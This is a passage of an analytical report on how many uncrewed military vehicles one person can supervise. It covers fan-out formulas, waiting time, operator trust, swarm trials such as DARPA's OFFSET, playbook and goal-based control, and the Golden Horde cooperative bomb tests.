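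Real requests bunch together. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 600 and 60 seconds, a standard queueing model gives these results for one pilot who notices every request immediately.

| Aircraft | Time the pilot is busy | Average wait before help starts | Aircraft not waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds | 5.7 |
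| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds | 7.3 |
| 11 | 84% | 129 seconds | 9.2 |

With 11 aircraft, the pilot is idle about a sixth of the time, but an aircraft that needs help waits more than two minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold would limit the pilot in this example to eight aircraft, because a ninth would keep the pilot busy 73% of the time.

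Assuming that aircraft will need attention at independent times is risky in war. If a jammer disrupts all 11 aircraft at once, the pilot needs 11 minutes to deal with them, and the last one waits ten. Average neglect time does not measure this clustering. It can stay at 600 seconds over a month in which all the aircraft have trouble on the same few afternoons.

Interaction time may also grow with the number of vehicles. Olsen and Wood divided it into checking which robot needs help, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If each additional aircraft added two seconds to every interaction in the example, the fan-out would fall from 11 to just under nine.

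Mixed fleets are also harder to supervise, because an operator who switches from a boat to an aircraft has to recall a different machine as well as a different problem. The order in which the operator attends to the vehicles matters too when their tasks differ. The operator can take identical vehicles on identical tasks as they come, but an aircraft following a missile launcher may need attention before one photographing an empty road.

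### Waiting in a queue and waiting unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula. A vehicle always waits a little during an interaction, while the person thinks and types, and they include this in IT. Their separate term, WT, covers the time before the interaction begins:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Part of WT is time spent waiting in a queue. For example, one aircraft loses its data link, and 20 seconds later, while the pilot is still working on that, a second reaches the end of its search pattern and circles until the pilot is free.

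The rest of WT is the time a vehicle waits because nobody has noticed its problem. For example, ice covers the camera of a third aircraft, and the pilot, who has nothing else to do, notices four minutes later. This wait comes from lost situation awareness, which can occur when the pilot is overloaded, bored or complacent.

If the waiting time in the earlier example is 60 seconds per cycle, the fan-out is 600/(60 + 60) + 1, or 6. One minute of delay in an 11-minute cycle cuts the predicted capacity nearly in half because it doubles the time each aircraft needs from its pilot.

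That calculation treats all waiting as a loss of the pilot's time. This is right when the pilot hasn't noticed a problem, but doubtful when an aircraft is waiting in a queue, because the pilot is then working on another aircraft and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. Queues harm the mission without taking up more of the pilot's time. The revised formula is also circular, since the waits depend on the number of vehicles it is supposed to predict. In the table, the average wait is 38 seconds with six aircraft and more than three times that with 11. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction.

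### The 2008 experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine were active-duty officers or members of an officer training corps, nine had some flying experience, and none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. The aircraft followed preplanned routes. Participants had to revise the plan when targets or threats changed and, in most versions, also had to arm and fire the weapons.

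Four versions of a scheduling display gave increasing amounts of help. Three people used each version.

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text, with the next action expected of the person |
| Passive | Drew the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to avoid them |
| Superactive | Armed and fired by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds |

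The superactive version uses management by exception, in which the machine announces its next action and proceeds unless someone objects. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits during interactions and 35 seconds for waits in queues. Typically, an aircraft kept circling over a target because the person had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area while nobody tried to redirect it.

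When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the automation. It fell least under management by exception, in which software arms and fires for the person. Vehicles should rarely have to queue for the person's attention in that mode, but people still failed to notice when the plan itself needed changing.

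The active version's suggestions removed one scheduling conflict at a time and sometimes created another. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. In the harder session, they lost significantly more time to unnoticed problems than users of the superactive version. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group was not effectively controlling even its four aircraft.

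Only three people used each version, so one or two unusual participants could have produced these differences, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so small a sample. Across both sessions, the version of the display had no statistically significant effect on waiting caused by lost awareness. The software also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so it may have counted a person who was silently thinking about a problem as unaware of it. Every participant supervised four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell calculated capacities from the measured delays but did not test whether anyone could supervise the calculated number.

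The finding that unnoticed problems caused more waiting than queues did is more useful than the percentages. A planner who looks only at how busy operators are will miss this, because much of the waiting happened while the operator was idle.

### What the operator believes the robot can do

Olsen and Wood had already found that neglect time depends on the user as well as the machine. They first measured it without a user, by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots well before the robots reached a dead end, and often set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

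Two decades later, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built this into the model. They split neglect time into how long the robot can run unaided and how long its operator estimates it can. The first sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

The patrol aircraft can illustrate the idea with simple arithmetic, though this is not Perkins and colleagues' equation. Each aircraft can run unattended for 600 seconds, so the limit is 11. A nervous pilot who checks each one after 240 seconds has time for only five. An overconfident pilot who leaves each for 1,200 seconds has time for 11 of the same aircraft, but each sits idle for ten minutes of every 21-minute cycle, so on average only about six are working.

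As Perkins and colleagues had predicted, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out in their study, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a second test setting, where the environment and the robots' behavior were more uncertain. After three experiments, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's attention matches the robots' ability, and not on the robots' autonomy alone.

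All of this work comes from the University of West Florida, so a test by another group would strengthen it. If the results are confirmed, a force could raise its fan-out without buying anything, by training operators to estimate neglect time accurately. It would have to repeat some of that training after each software update, because an update changes the aircraft's real neglect time immediately, but operators take longer to adjust their estimates.

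### Why swarms escape the formula

One way to test the limit is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found this plateau at about eight robots in a simulated search, and that some swarm tasks have no plateau. The robots in the swarm experiments had no autonomy, so robots do not always need to be intelligent for one person to control many of them.

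The formula charges each vehicle separately for the person's time. In a swarm, the person commands a group and software decides which member does what. Nehme and Cummings describe operators doing something similar in their heads when they divide a fleet into a coastal group and an inland group to make it easier to follow. If one command serves *g* vehicles, and NT and IT now refer to a whole group, then

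vehicles = *g* × (NT/IT + 1)

With groups of ten and the earlier times, one person could supervise 110 vehicles. Nothing in the formula limits *g*.

A group may need more help than a single vehicle. If each of the 110 aircraft still needed its own minute of attention in every 11-minute cycle, supervising them would keep ten people fully occupied. One person can supervise them all only if each group solves its members' problems or the commander accepts losing the aircraft that get into trouble. Swarms therefore suit cheap vehicles and tasks in which one machine can easily replace another. Any commander would be tempted to look after a group of ten large armed jets one by one.

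Group command also makes it harder for the person to observe and direct individual members of the team. Perkins found a measurable trade-off between this ability and team size. A commander may know that the northern group is searching a street without knowing that its third drone has stopped. Under the original formula, that drone counts as waiting unnoticed, but the group's search may still be going well enough.

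### DARPA's OFFSET trials

The largest public test of group command was OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots through mock towns on US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one team, led by Raytheon BBN, at the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They answer the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with an emphatic yes.

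The commander stood in a closed room with a virtual reality headset and could not see the swarm directly. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and rehearsed it in simulation. During the mission, the commander could launch whole phases of the plan or add new tactics. A program called the dispatcher then chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's account of the trials, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

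On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the opening plan assigned 91 physical vehicles to eight tactics, an average of about 11 each. One person was therefore starting eight group tasks, which is within the range of single aircraft that people had managed in earlier simulations.

| Vehicles | 16 November, one commander | 18 November, last shift, two commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Physical vehicles in the launch area | 91 | 140 |
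| Simulated vehicles added later | 30 | 50 |
| Different vehicles deployed | 74 physical ones in the first 35 minutes; 103 once simulated ones had joined | 110 |

The figure of 100 therefore needs qualification. On the first of these days, the commander exceeded it only when simulated vehicles were included, and on the second, two commanders divided the town between them. The counts also include all vehicles deployed at any point in a period, even if they were not in action at the same time. The small aircraft flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and the exercise's imaginary enemy put many vehicles out of action soon after launch. Some physical vehicles received a task but never carried it out.

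*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, the system from the programme's other team, led by Northrop Grumman. The team tested RISE at five urban training ranges over four years. At the final exercise, the team set out to learn whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

#### Measured workload

Sensors on the Raytheon team's commanders recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these with noise levels into a workload score, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) indicated overload and none indicated underload. On 16 November, 16% of scores indicated overload while the visitors watched, compared with about 5% after they left. The commander that day had rated the stress at the top of the scale shortly before the shift, so the audience probably caused some of the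 difference.

The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The commander had so far tasked only two physical aircraft in that shift. The team's LTE network, which carried all communication with the vehicles, kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that would not respond. Neither fan-out formula predicts that a fault in the shared control system can overload a supervisor with few vehicles out, because both calculate the supervisor's work from the number of vehicles and the help each one needs.

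The 3% figure might be too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the score used an average value from an earlier model. It would therefore have missed any visual overload, and one of the two commanders ranked vision as the largest part of the job. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and speech data was missing for several. The algorithm and its thresholds came from a laboratory task based on supervising a single aircraft. Stress also appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, which would make overload look more common than it was.

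A workload score also can't detect the main problem in the 2008 experiment, which was that commanders failed to notice stationary robots, because a commander who has missed ten of them may still have a normal heart rate.

The trial had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues belonged to the organisations that built the swarm, and Adams had helped to create the workload algorithm. The trial therefore shows what experts can do with a system they helped to build. It did not test ordinary soldiers, who might do much worse after a short course, or might need less help from the interface than its designers think.

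#### Failures in the field

Vehicles routinely blocked one another's paths when dozens launched together. They usually resolved this themselves, and when they didn't, the commander could nudge a blocked vehicle to a new position or send it home. The problem was serious enough for a separate paper, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Congestion can also lead a commander to manage individual vehicles despite having group commands. On the visitors' day, the commander intervened early to clear the blockages instead of letting the vehicles resolve them, and workload rose.

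The shift on 17 November had the worst failures. Each time the network restarted, the team had to restart the dispatcher and all the vehicles. When the physical swarm finally launched, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one older type began falling out of the sky. The commander's display was not receiving position data at the time, so the recall had to wait until the data returned. Adams and colleagues suspect that the wind tilted these drones beyond their set limits. Every drone of that type had the same weakness and met the same wind, so they failed together.

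Network trouble returned in the final shift. A commander tried to launch five aircraft for a target that several had to approach at once, but only one took off.

Trust also limited the commanders. In some shifts the swarm mixed physical and simulated drones, and the dispatcher could assign either kind to a task. One commander had to use only simulated drones because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. The commander picked them by hand from a crowded display and described feeling "red lined". The 2025 model describes a gap between ability and belief, but here the commander's low estimate of the automatic allocation was correct. It was not safe for that job, so the commander again had to attend to each vehicle separately.

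The phrase "single human" also leaves out most of the staff. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher's computer and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the imaginary enemy had disabled. A team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. A unit that replaced 90 pilots with one commander would still have needed other staff.

### Launching, supervising and judging targets

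A claim about how many vehicles one person can handle can refer to the number of vehicles the person can launch, the number they can supervise, or the number of possible targets they can judge individually. Supervising a vehicle means noticing when it needs help and providing that help in time. A single button can launch any number of vehicles, so the number a person can launch is almost no guide to how many they can supervise or how many targets they can judge.

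Drones in Ukraine show that better automation need not greatly increase the number of vehicles one person can supervise. With terminal guidance, software flies the last part of an attack and frees the pilot for that time. Suppose the pilot steers by hand for ten minutes and the software then covers the last kilometre in 50 seconds. The neglect time is 50 seconds and the interaction time is 600 seconds, so the fan-out is 50/600 + 1, or about 1.08. Terminal guidance may greatly improve the chance of a hit, as users and makers claim, but Ukraine would still need almost as many pilots per drone in the air. To reduce that number substantially, software would also have to fly the ten minutes before lock-on.

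A fighter pilot who directs Collaborative Combat Aircraft has a different difficulty, because flying the fighter already takes up most of the pilot's attention. If only a share *s* is left for the uncrewed aircraft, the basic formula becomes

FO = *s* × (NT/IT + 1)

A pilot who can spare only a fifth of their attention can supervise two aircraft instead of the 11 in the example. Pilots also tend to lose that spare attention when they come under attack, which is when the uncrewed aircraft are most likely to need new orders.

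The work of judging targets also limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, and this limit depends on how many possible targets the vehicles find. Suppose 100 drones each find one every half hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to judge each. That makes 200 judgements an hour, or 100 minutes of work, which would keep two people busy for most of the hour. Three people would be needed to keep each one's workload below 70% of the hour. Commanding the drones in groups doesn't reduce this work. It may add to it, because larger swarms search more ground and find more objects to judge.

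In the OFFSET trials, the commander rarely had to judge whether the software had identified an object correctly, because printed markers, similar to barcodes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read the marker's number, and the software looked it up in a table and triggered the response. The trials are good evidence about launching and directing a swarm, but in a real town somebody would have to identify people and vehicles from pictures, as fast as the swarm sent them.

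## Control granularity: commands, programs and plays

Operators spend part of their time on each vehicle giving commands, and a command takes longer the more they have to specify. The U.S. Air Force volume orders its four grades of control granularity from fine to coarse: manual, programmable, playbook and goal-based control. It gives no measure of how far apart they are. A simple measure is the number of values a person has to supply at each grade for the same task.

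### One road search at three grades

A drone has to search 12 kilometres of winding road for vehicles. At 20 metres a second, this takes ten minutes. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

Under manual control, the pilot steers the drone along the road and points its camera. If the pilot corrects the flight path every two seconds and the camera every five, the search takes 300 + 120 = 420 inputs.

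Under programmable control, the pilot sets up the search before take-off. The road might need 25 waypoints, each with a latitude, longitude, height and speed, which makes 100 values. Each of the 24 legs between them needs a camera angle and a zoom setting, which adds 48. Two more values set the fuel reserve and the drone's response to a lost link.

Under playbook control, the pilot calls a "search road" play and specifies the road, its two ends, the drone and a deadline. Software works out the waypoints from a map, and the play supplies default settings for everything else.

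| Grade | What the person specifies | Values | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Every correction to the flight path and the camera | 420 | During the search |
| Programmable | Waypoints, camera settings, fuel reserve, response to a lost link | 150 | Before take-off |
| Playbook | Road, two ends, drone, deadline | 5 | Before take-off or in flight |

Under goal-based control, the pilot would not even specify the road. The pilot might ask to be warned of any vehicle approaching a village, and the software would have to work out that this meant searching roads.

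The pilot enters a thirtieth as many values for the play as for the program. The other 145 are waypoints that the software calculates and defaults that the play's author chose, perhaps a year earlier and with a different landscape in mind. Checking all of these values takes up much of the time the play saved, but a pilot who skips the checks relies on the choices of someone who has never seen this road. Coarser control therefore replaces some of the work of entering commands with the work of checking plans.

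The last column also matters because manual inputs respond to what the pilot sees at that moment, whereas programmed values are all set before take-off, when the pilot knows least about the road. If the camera shows something odd under the trees at the seventh kilometre, the programmed drone flies on at the speed the pilot typed in that morning, but a pilot with a playbook can call another play.

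Plays also take work to write and test. If "search road" takes 40 hours to prepare and cuts the set-up time for each search from 25 minutes to one, it saves time only after 100 searches. Playbooks therefore suit tasks that come up often in much the same form.

### How a playbook works

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) and borrowed the name from sport. A team practises its plays in advance, so every player knows what to do from one short call but still adapts to the other side.

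Their playbook is based on a hierarchy of tasks that the person and the software share. "Search road" is near the top and divides into smaller tasks, such as flying to the road, following it, photographing vehicles and returning. These divide further into actions that the drone can carry out directly. A task may have several alternative methods. For example, the drone could follow the road from directly above, keep to one side of it or zigzag across it.

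The operator can fix any of these choices as a constraint or leave them open. A planner then looks for a combination that satisfies every constraint. In the road search, three methods, four available drones, three height bands and two directions of travel make 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible plans. The planner narrows them down as follows:

- The deadline rules out the zigzag, which is too slow, and leaves 48.
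- A rule against low flight near the village removes the lowest height band and leaves 32.
- The pilot has asked for the second drone, which leaves 8.

The planner picks the quickest of the eight and fills in the waypoints. If the pilot adds a constraint that rules out all eight, the planner has to report which constraints conflict, because the pilot can't tell from "no plan found" what to change.

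A fixed program does the same thing every time, but a play can produce different plans on different days. If tomorrow's deadline is later, the drone can zigzag again. This makes plays more useful than fixed programs but harder to predict. A pilot who has called "search road" twenty times and always seen the drone follow the road may mistake the first zigzag for a fault.

Designers also have to choose which settings to show the operator. In *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016) describe a concept for air battles in which software on each aircraft breaks assigned tasks into low-level actions. They argue that people can direct such software only if its adjustable parameters are meaningful to them and sit at the right level of abstraction. "Stay out of sight of the village" is a much more useful setting for a pilot than "minimum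 lateral offset, 340 metres", although the software may convert one into the other.

That conversion can fail. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives the example of a soldier who tells a squad of robots to watch a shed behind a building. The robots may not have mapped the back of the building yet, so the software has nothing to connect with the word "shed". If the software misinterprets one of the five values in a play, it can send the drone to the wrong road, whereas one wrong waypoint in a program of 25 usually spoils only part of the search.

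### Delegating at several depths

A hierarchy lets the operator give commands at any level. A busy pilot calls "search road" and accepts whatever plan the software returns. Another pilot calls the same play but chooses the search method, because the sun is low and only one side of the road is free of glare. A third leaves most of the search to the software but enters waypoints by hand for the last kilometre, around a bridge. All three use the same system for the same task, so control granularity is partly a property of each command. A system's grade shows only the coarsest command it accepts.

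Young and Kott describe similar mixtures for squads of three to ten small ground robots. In sequencing, the operator gives each robot its own task, one after another, then adjusts the timing between them. In playbook control, the operator calls one coordinated plan for the whole squad. An operator can also call a play and later give one robot a new task, or go through a play's tasks and decide which to control personally.

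Their example is a platoon that has cleared a building and leaves a few robots and sensors to guard it so that all the soldiers can move on. The soldier in charge of the robots is still fighting and has little attention to spare, so being able to direct the whole squad with one call helps a great deal. Sending one robot to watch the back door is a small change for the soldier but a larger one for the planner. If that robot was patrolling the second floor, another has to take over its patrol, or the soldier has to know that the floor is unwatched. Fine-grained commands can therefore disrupt parts of a coarse plan that the operator did not mean to change.

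In Johnson's (2025) terms, playbook control is adaptable automation, because the person decides when to hand over more or less of the work. In adaptive automation, the system makes that change itself when it detects a trigger, such as a rise in the operator's workload. An adaptable system is less likely to surprise the operator, but deciding how much to delegate is extra work, and the need for it often arises when the operator is busiest. Miller and Parasuraman describe a related trade-off, in which giving a machine more of the decisions without changing its competence lowers the person's workload but makes the machine's behaviour less predictable to them.

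The coarseness of a command does not determine how much authority the software has. After the pilot calls "search road", the planner might show its plan and wait for approval, start at once, or start after a delay unless the pilot objects. The most automated version of the four-aircraft experiment described earlier used the delayed start. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of that work, reports that this version performed best on several measures but that its aircraft destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The experiment was small and did not use plays, but its results are a reason to let a search start by default and to require a person's approval for a strike.

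### Experiments with plays

In 2005, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues published three experiments using RoboFlag, a computer version of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots against a software-controlled team of the same size. Depending on the interface, participants could send robots to individual waypoints, call simple plays such as patrolling the border, or do both. They could not predict whether the opposing team would attack, defend or mix the two.

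Participants who could use both plays and waypoints generally won more often and finished faster than those who had only one. In a 2006 follow-up, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman measured how much time participants lost when they switched strategies, such as from attack to defence. Everyone lost some time, but participants with both kinds of control lost less than those who had only the automatic behaviours.

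These results are better evidence for flexibility than for coarse control, because participants who had only plays did worse than those who had both. The game also made it easy to see when a play was going wrong, because the robots were on one screen and their behaviours were simple. Real plays involve more steps, some of them out of the operator's sight.

Shaw, Emfield and colleagues (2010) compared three levels of delegation in a simulation of three uncrewed aircraft. They also varied the workload by changing how often events occurred in the main task and a side task. Here too, participants did best with the interface that offered the widest choice of commands, which let them call the coarsest commands and still take manual control. This held at both workloads.

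The Air Force Research Laboratory took play calling much further in IMPACT, a project with the Army and the Navy. One operator defended a simulated military base with 12 uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The operator could call a play by mouse, touch or voice, for example to inspect a point on the perimeter. Software recommended a vehicle, planned its route and showed the result, which the operator could change before starting the play. (The experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier came from the same project.)

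In an evaluation published in 2017, Behymer and colleagues compared the full IMPACT system with a baseline version that gave the operator less automated help. Operators performed their missions better with the full system and preferred it. This is good evidence that one person can use a rich playbook with a mixed fleet, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence about control granularity, because the full system also helped operators choose vehicles and keep track of tasks, which could account for part of the improvement. To isolate the effect of plays, an experiment would have to vary only how much detail the operator enters, with the same planner, displays and vehicles.

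### When no play fits

Shaw and colleagues gave their participants one event, which they called a "non-optimal play environment" event, that the plays handled badly and that called for manual control. Participants responded fastest when they had both the coarsest commands and manual control, although people used to plays might be expected to be slow to abandon them. The plays may have left them more attention for unexpected events.

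That is encouraging, but the participants had used the system only briefly and faced only one such event. After a year in which plays handled nearly everything, the loss of skill discussed earlier could offset the benefit of spare attention.

How often a play has to fit before it saves time depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the share of tasks that fit a play, *p* the time it takes to call one, *m* the time it takes to program the task by hand, and *d* the time the operator needs to realise that the play does not fit. An operator who always tries a play first spends, on average,

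*p* + (1 − *q*)(*d* + *m*)

This is less than *m* when

*q* > (*p* + *d*) / (*d* + *m*)

If it takes one minute to call the play, 25 to program the search and 10 to recognise a bad fit, plays save time on average as long as they fit more than 11/35 of the tasks, or about 31%. But when the play doesn't fit, the drone gets its correct instructions after 36 minutes instead of 25. This delay falls on the unusual cases, which an enemy in war has a reason to produce.

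The recognition time *d* is the most dangerous of the four because it has no upper limit. Plays that fail outright are easy to spot. But suppose the pilot calls "search road", a play written for open country, in a forest where the camera can't see under the trees from the default height. The drone completes the play, reports no vehicles and flies home. The software reports success, and the pilot may never learn that the search failed.

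Authors can reduce this risk by listing the conditions a play needs, so that the planner rejects the call or warns the operator when those conditions are not met. For example, "Search road" might require a clear view of at least 80% of the road surface. Such checks cover only what the author thought of, so operators still need access to finer control for everything else, as the RoboFlag results also suggest.

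### Does queuing tasks in advance lower awareness?

One design rule in the U.S. Air Force volume is to avoid queuing tasks in advance, as when a pilot enters a series of waypoints into a flight management system. According to the volume, queuing leaves people more out of the loop than involving them at each step. Endsley's warning about coarse control rests on the same finding, so both depend on what the experiments measured.

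The research began with ten levels of automation, which Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested on 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) appears to describe the same experiment. In the task, coloured boxes of various sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred a penalty for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants had to prioritise.

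Each participant completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the participant had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the participant answered questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. The study therefore measured awareness and recovery in different trials.

Two of the ten levels involved queuing. In "batch processing", participants decided which boxes to deal with and queued them for the computer. In "automated decision making", person and computer both proposed options and the computer chose between them. In "action support", by contrast, participants selected boxes one at a time and the computer only helped to eliminate them.

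| Level of automation | Who chose the boxes | Queue | Recovery after a failure | Understanding of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | No | Better | Worse |
| Batch processing | Person | Yes | Worse | Worse |
| Automated decision making | Computer | Yes | Worse | Better |

At the levels with queues, people took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that people were concentrating on future tasks and ignoring the system's current state.

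Understanding of the situation was the only part of awareness that differed significantly between levels. It was better when the computer made or shared the choice, with or without a queue, and worse when people chose alone, even under fully manual control. This was probably because choosing left them less time to look around. The experiment therefore shows that queuing slows recovery, but not that it lowers awareness. It also cannot support fine distinctions between levels, because each level had only six trials with failures and six with questions if the experimenters divided the trials evenly.

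The Air Force volume supports its claim about awareness with a later paper, *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004). The study behind it was probably Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people did a similar task at five of the levels of automation while also monitoring a gauge. The automation ran for between none and all of the time. Awareness varied with the level of automation and was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped only with monitoring or carrying out decisions.

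Batch processing was the only one of these five levels at which people both generated the options and chose between them without help. If awareness was lower there, the queue or the burden of making every decision might have been the cause. Separating these causes would require a level like action support, in which people make every decision but submit them one at a time. The later study left out action support.

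The dissertation also found that batch processing gave the best overall performance. In the first experiment, it was one of the two levels at which people dealt with the most boxes while the automation worked. A designer who follows the advice against queues may therefore give up some performance during normal operation in return for faster recovery when the automation fails.

#### From queues to plays

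The explanation for slow recovery was that people building a queue think about the future and stop attending to the present. A pilot typing in 25 waypoints is in the same position. Calling a play takes only a few seconds, after which the pilot can return to the present situation. On this account, playbook control should harm awareness less than programmable control does, even though it is coarser. This contradicts the prediction in the Air Force volume that awareness falls as control becomes coarser.

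Other features of plays could make recovery harder. A pilot who queues commands chooses each one, and so knows after a failure what should have happened next. With a play, the planner makes most of those decisions, and the pilot has to reconstruct them or read them from a display. Modern planners also change the plan during the mission, so the drone may no longer be following the plan the pilot approved.

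When people call a play, they know what to expect and can compare it with what happens. A pilot who called "search road" knows that the drone should be somewhere along the road, and will notice if it turns towards the sea. This helps the pilot catch large errors, but not a drone that follows the right road at a height useless for searching.

The laboratory failures also differ from failures in service. In the laboratory, the whole task returned to the operator at the finest level of control three times in ten minutes. In service, an operator can often respond to a failed play by calling another, as long as the fault lies in the plan and not in the drone. The evidence on queuing is therefore a good reason to test recovery from failed plays, but it does not measure that recovery.

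### Golden Horde

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Golden Horde programme built plays into weapons. Engineers modified the Small Diameter Bomb, a 250-pound glide bomb, by adding a radio that links it to other bombs, a seeker that detects GPS jammers and a processor with software that lets the bombs cooperate. The aim was for a group of bombs to adjust its attack after release.

Before the flight, mission planners loaded a list of approved plays, a set of targets with priorities, and the rules of engagement. Each play became active or inactive when the group met conditions the planners had defined. Within those limits, the software chose which play to run and which bomb to send to each target. The laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because they could use only approved plays and had to follow the rules of engagement.

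In the first flight, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. They linked up, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not a top priority under the loaded rules, so the software selected the two highest-priority targets instead. However, the bombs carried an improper software load, and the resulting guidance commands never reached their navigation systems. Without the target locations, both bombs flew to a fail-safe point that the planners had chosen in advance.

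The plays seem to have worked, and the fault lay in the connection between the decision-making software and the steering software. A review of the approved plays would not have found it, because they describe what the bombs should decide, not whether the decision reaches the fins. The fail-safe point limited the consequences. Such a point is easier to provide for a glide bomb over a test range than for most other vehicles, since the bomb has to come down within minutes anyway and the planners can choose a harmless place.

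The laboratory flew four bombs in February 2021 and six in May, and reported success both times. The bombs coordinated the timing of their attacks, and in the May test they also exchanged data with a ground station, which sent them a new target location. The flights showed that the bombs could carry out the approved behaviours, but not how reliably they could do so. The Air Force did not field the modified bomb and moved the work to a simulation environment called Colosseum.

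Golden Horde's commands were coarse and given entirely in advance. Once the two bombs in the first flight had left the aircraft, the pilot's attention made no difference to where they landed. The planners' foresight mattered much more. They had ranked the jammer below other targets, which was reasonable for that test. In a real attack, the jammer might be protecting the most important target, and the right choice would be to destroy the jammer first. The bombs could make that choice only if a planner had anticipated the situation and loaded a play for it.

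## Tasking by goals and in plain language

Golden Horde's planners had to load a play for every situation in which they wanted the bombs to behave differently. Goal-based control removes that work because the commander states a result and software works out the steps. But the software then has to supply the subtasks, priorities, limits and end point that a play's author would have chosen in advance.

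Suppose the commander of a small outpost has six drones, two of them armed, and two wheeled robots with lights and loudspeakers. At dusk the commander types "keep this road closed until dawn". The software then has to fill in at least eight details that the order leaves out.

| What the order does not state | Harmless choice | Harmful choice | Constraint that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stretch of road | Close it at the bridge outside the village | Close the village's only street | "Between the bridge and the quarry" |
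| Which subtasks "closed" involves | Watch both ends and turn vehicles back | Destroy the bridge | "Leave the road usable" |
| Who may still pass | Let ambulances through | Turn back an ambulance | "Ambulances may pass after a camera check" |
| What to do if a driver won't stop | Warn, follow and report | Fire on the car | "No weapons without my approval" |
| How the task ranks against others | Leave one drone watching the outpost | Send all six to the road | "Keep one drone over the outpost" |
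| How to last the night | Fly in shifts | Launch every drone at once, so that all need charging by 10 p.m. | "At least two drones over the road at all times" |
| What to do if the link fails | Hold the robots in place and start nothing new | Chase a car across country | "Without a link, stay within 200 metres of the road" |
| When to stop | Reopen at the published time of sunrise | Wait for a light sensor, which reads "dark" under heavy cloud while a relief convoy queues | "Reopen at 06:10 local time" |

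With all eight constraints, the six-word order grows to about 60 words. If the constraints were left out and the software chose sensibly 95% of the time at each gap, with independent choices, it would get all eight right on only 66% of nights (0.95⁸). To raise that to 95% of nights, it would have to choose sensibly about 99.4% of the time at each gap.

The commander also can't write a constraint to cover a gap nobody has noticed. For example, the outpost's own patrol may need the road at 3 a.m. to bring back a wounded soldier by truck, but none of the eight constraints lets the truck through.

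### What human subordinates bring

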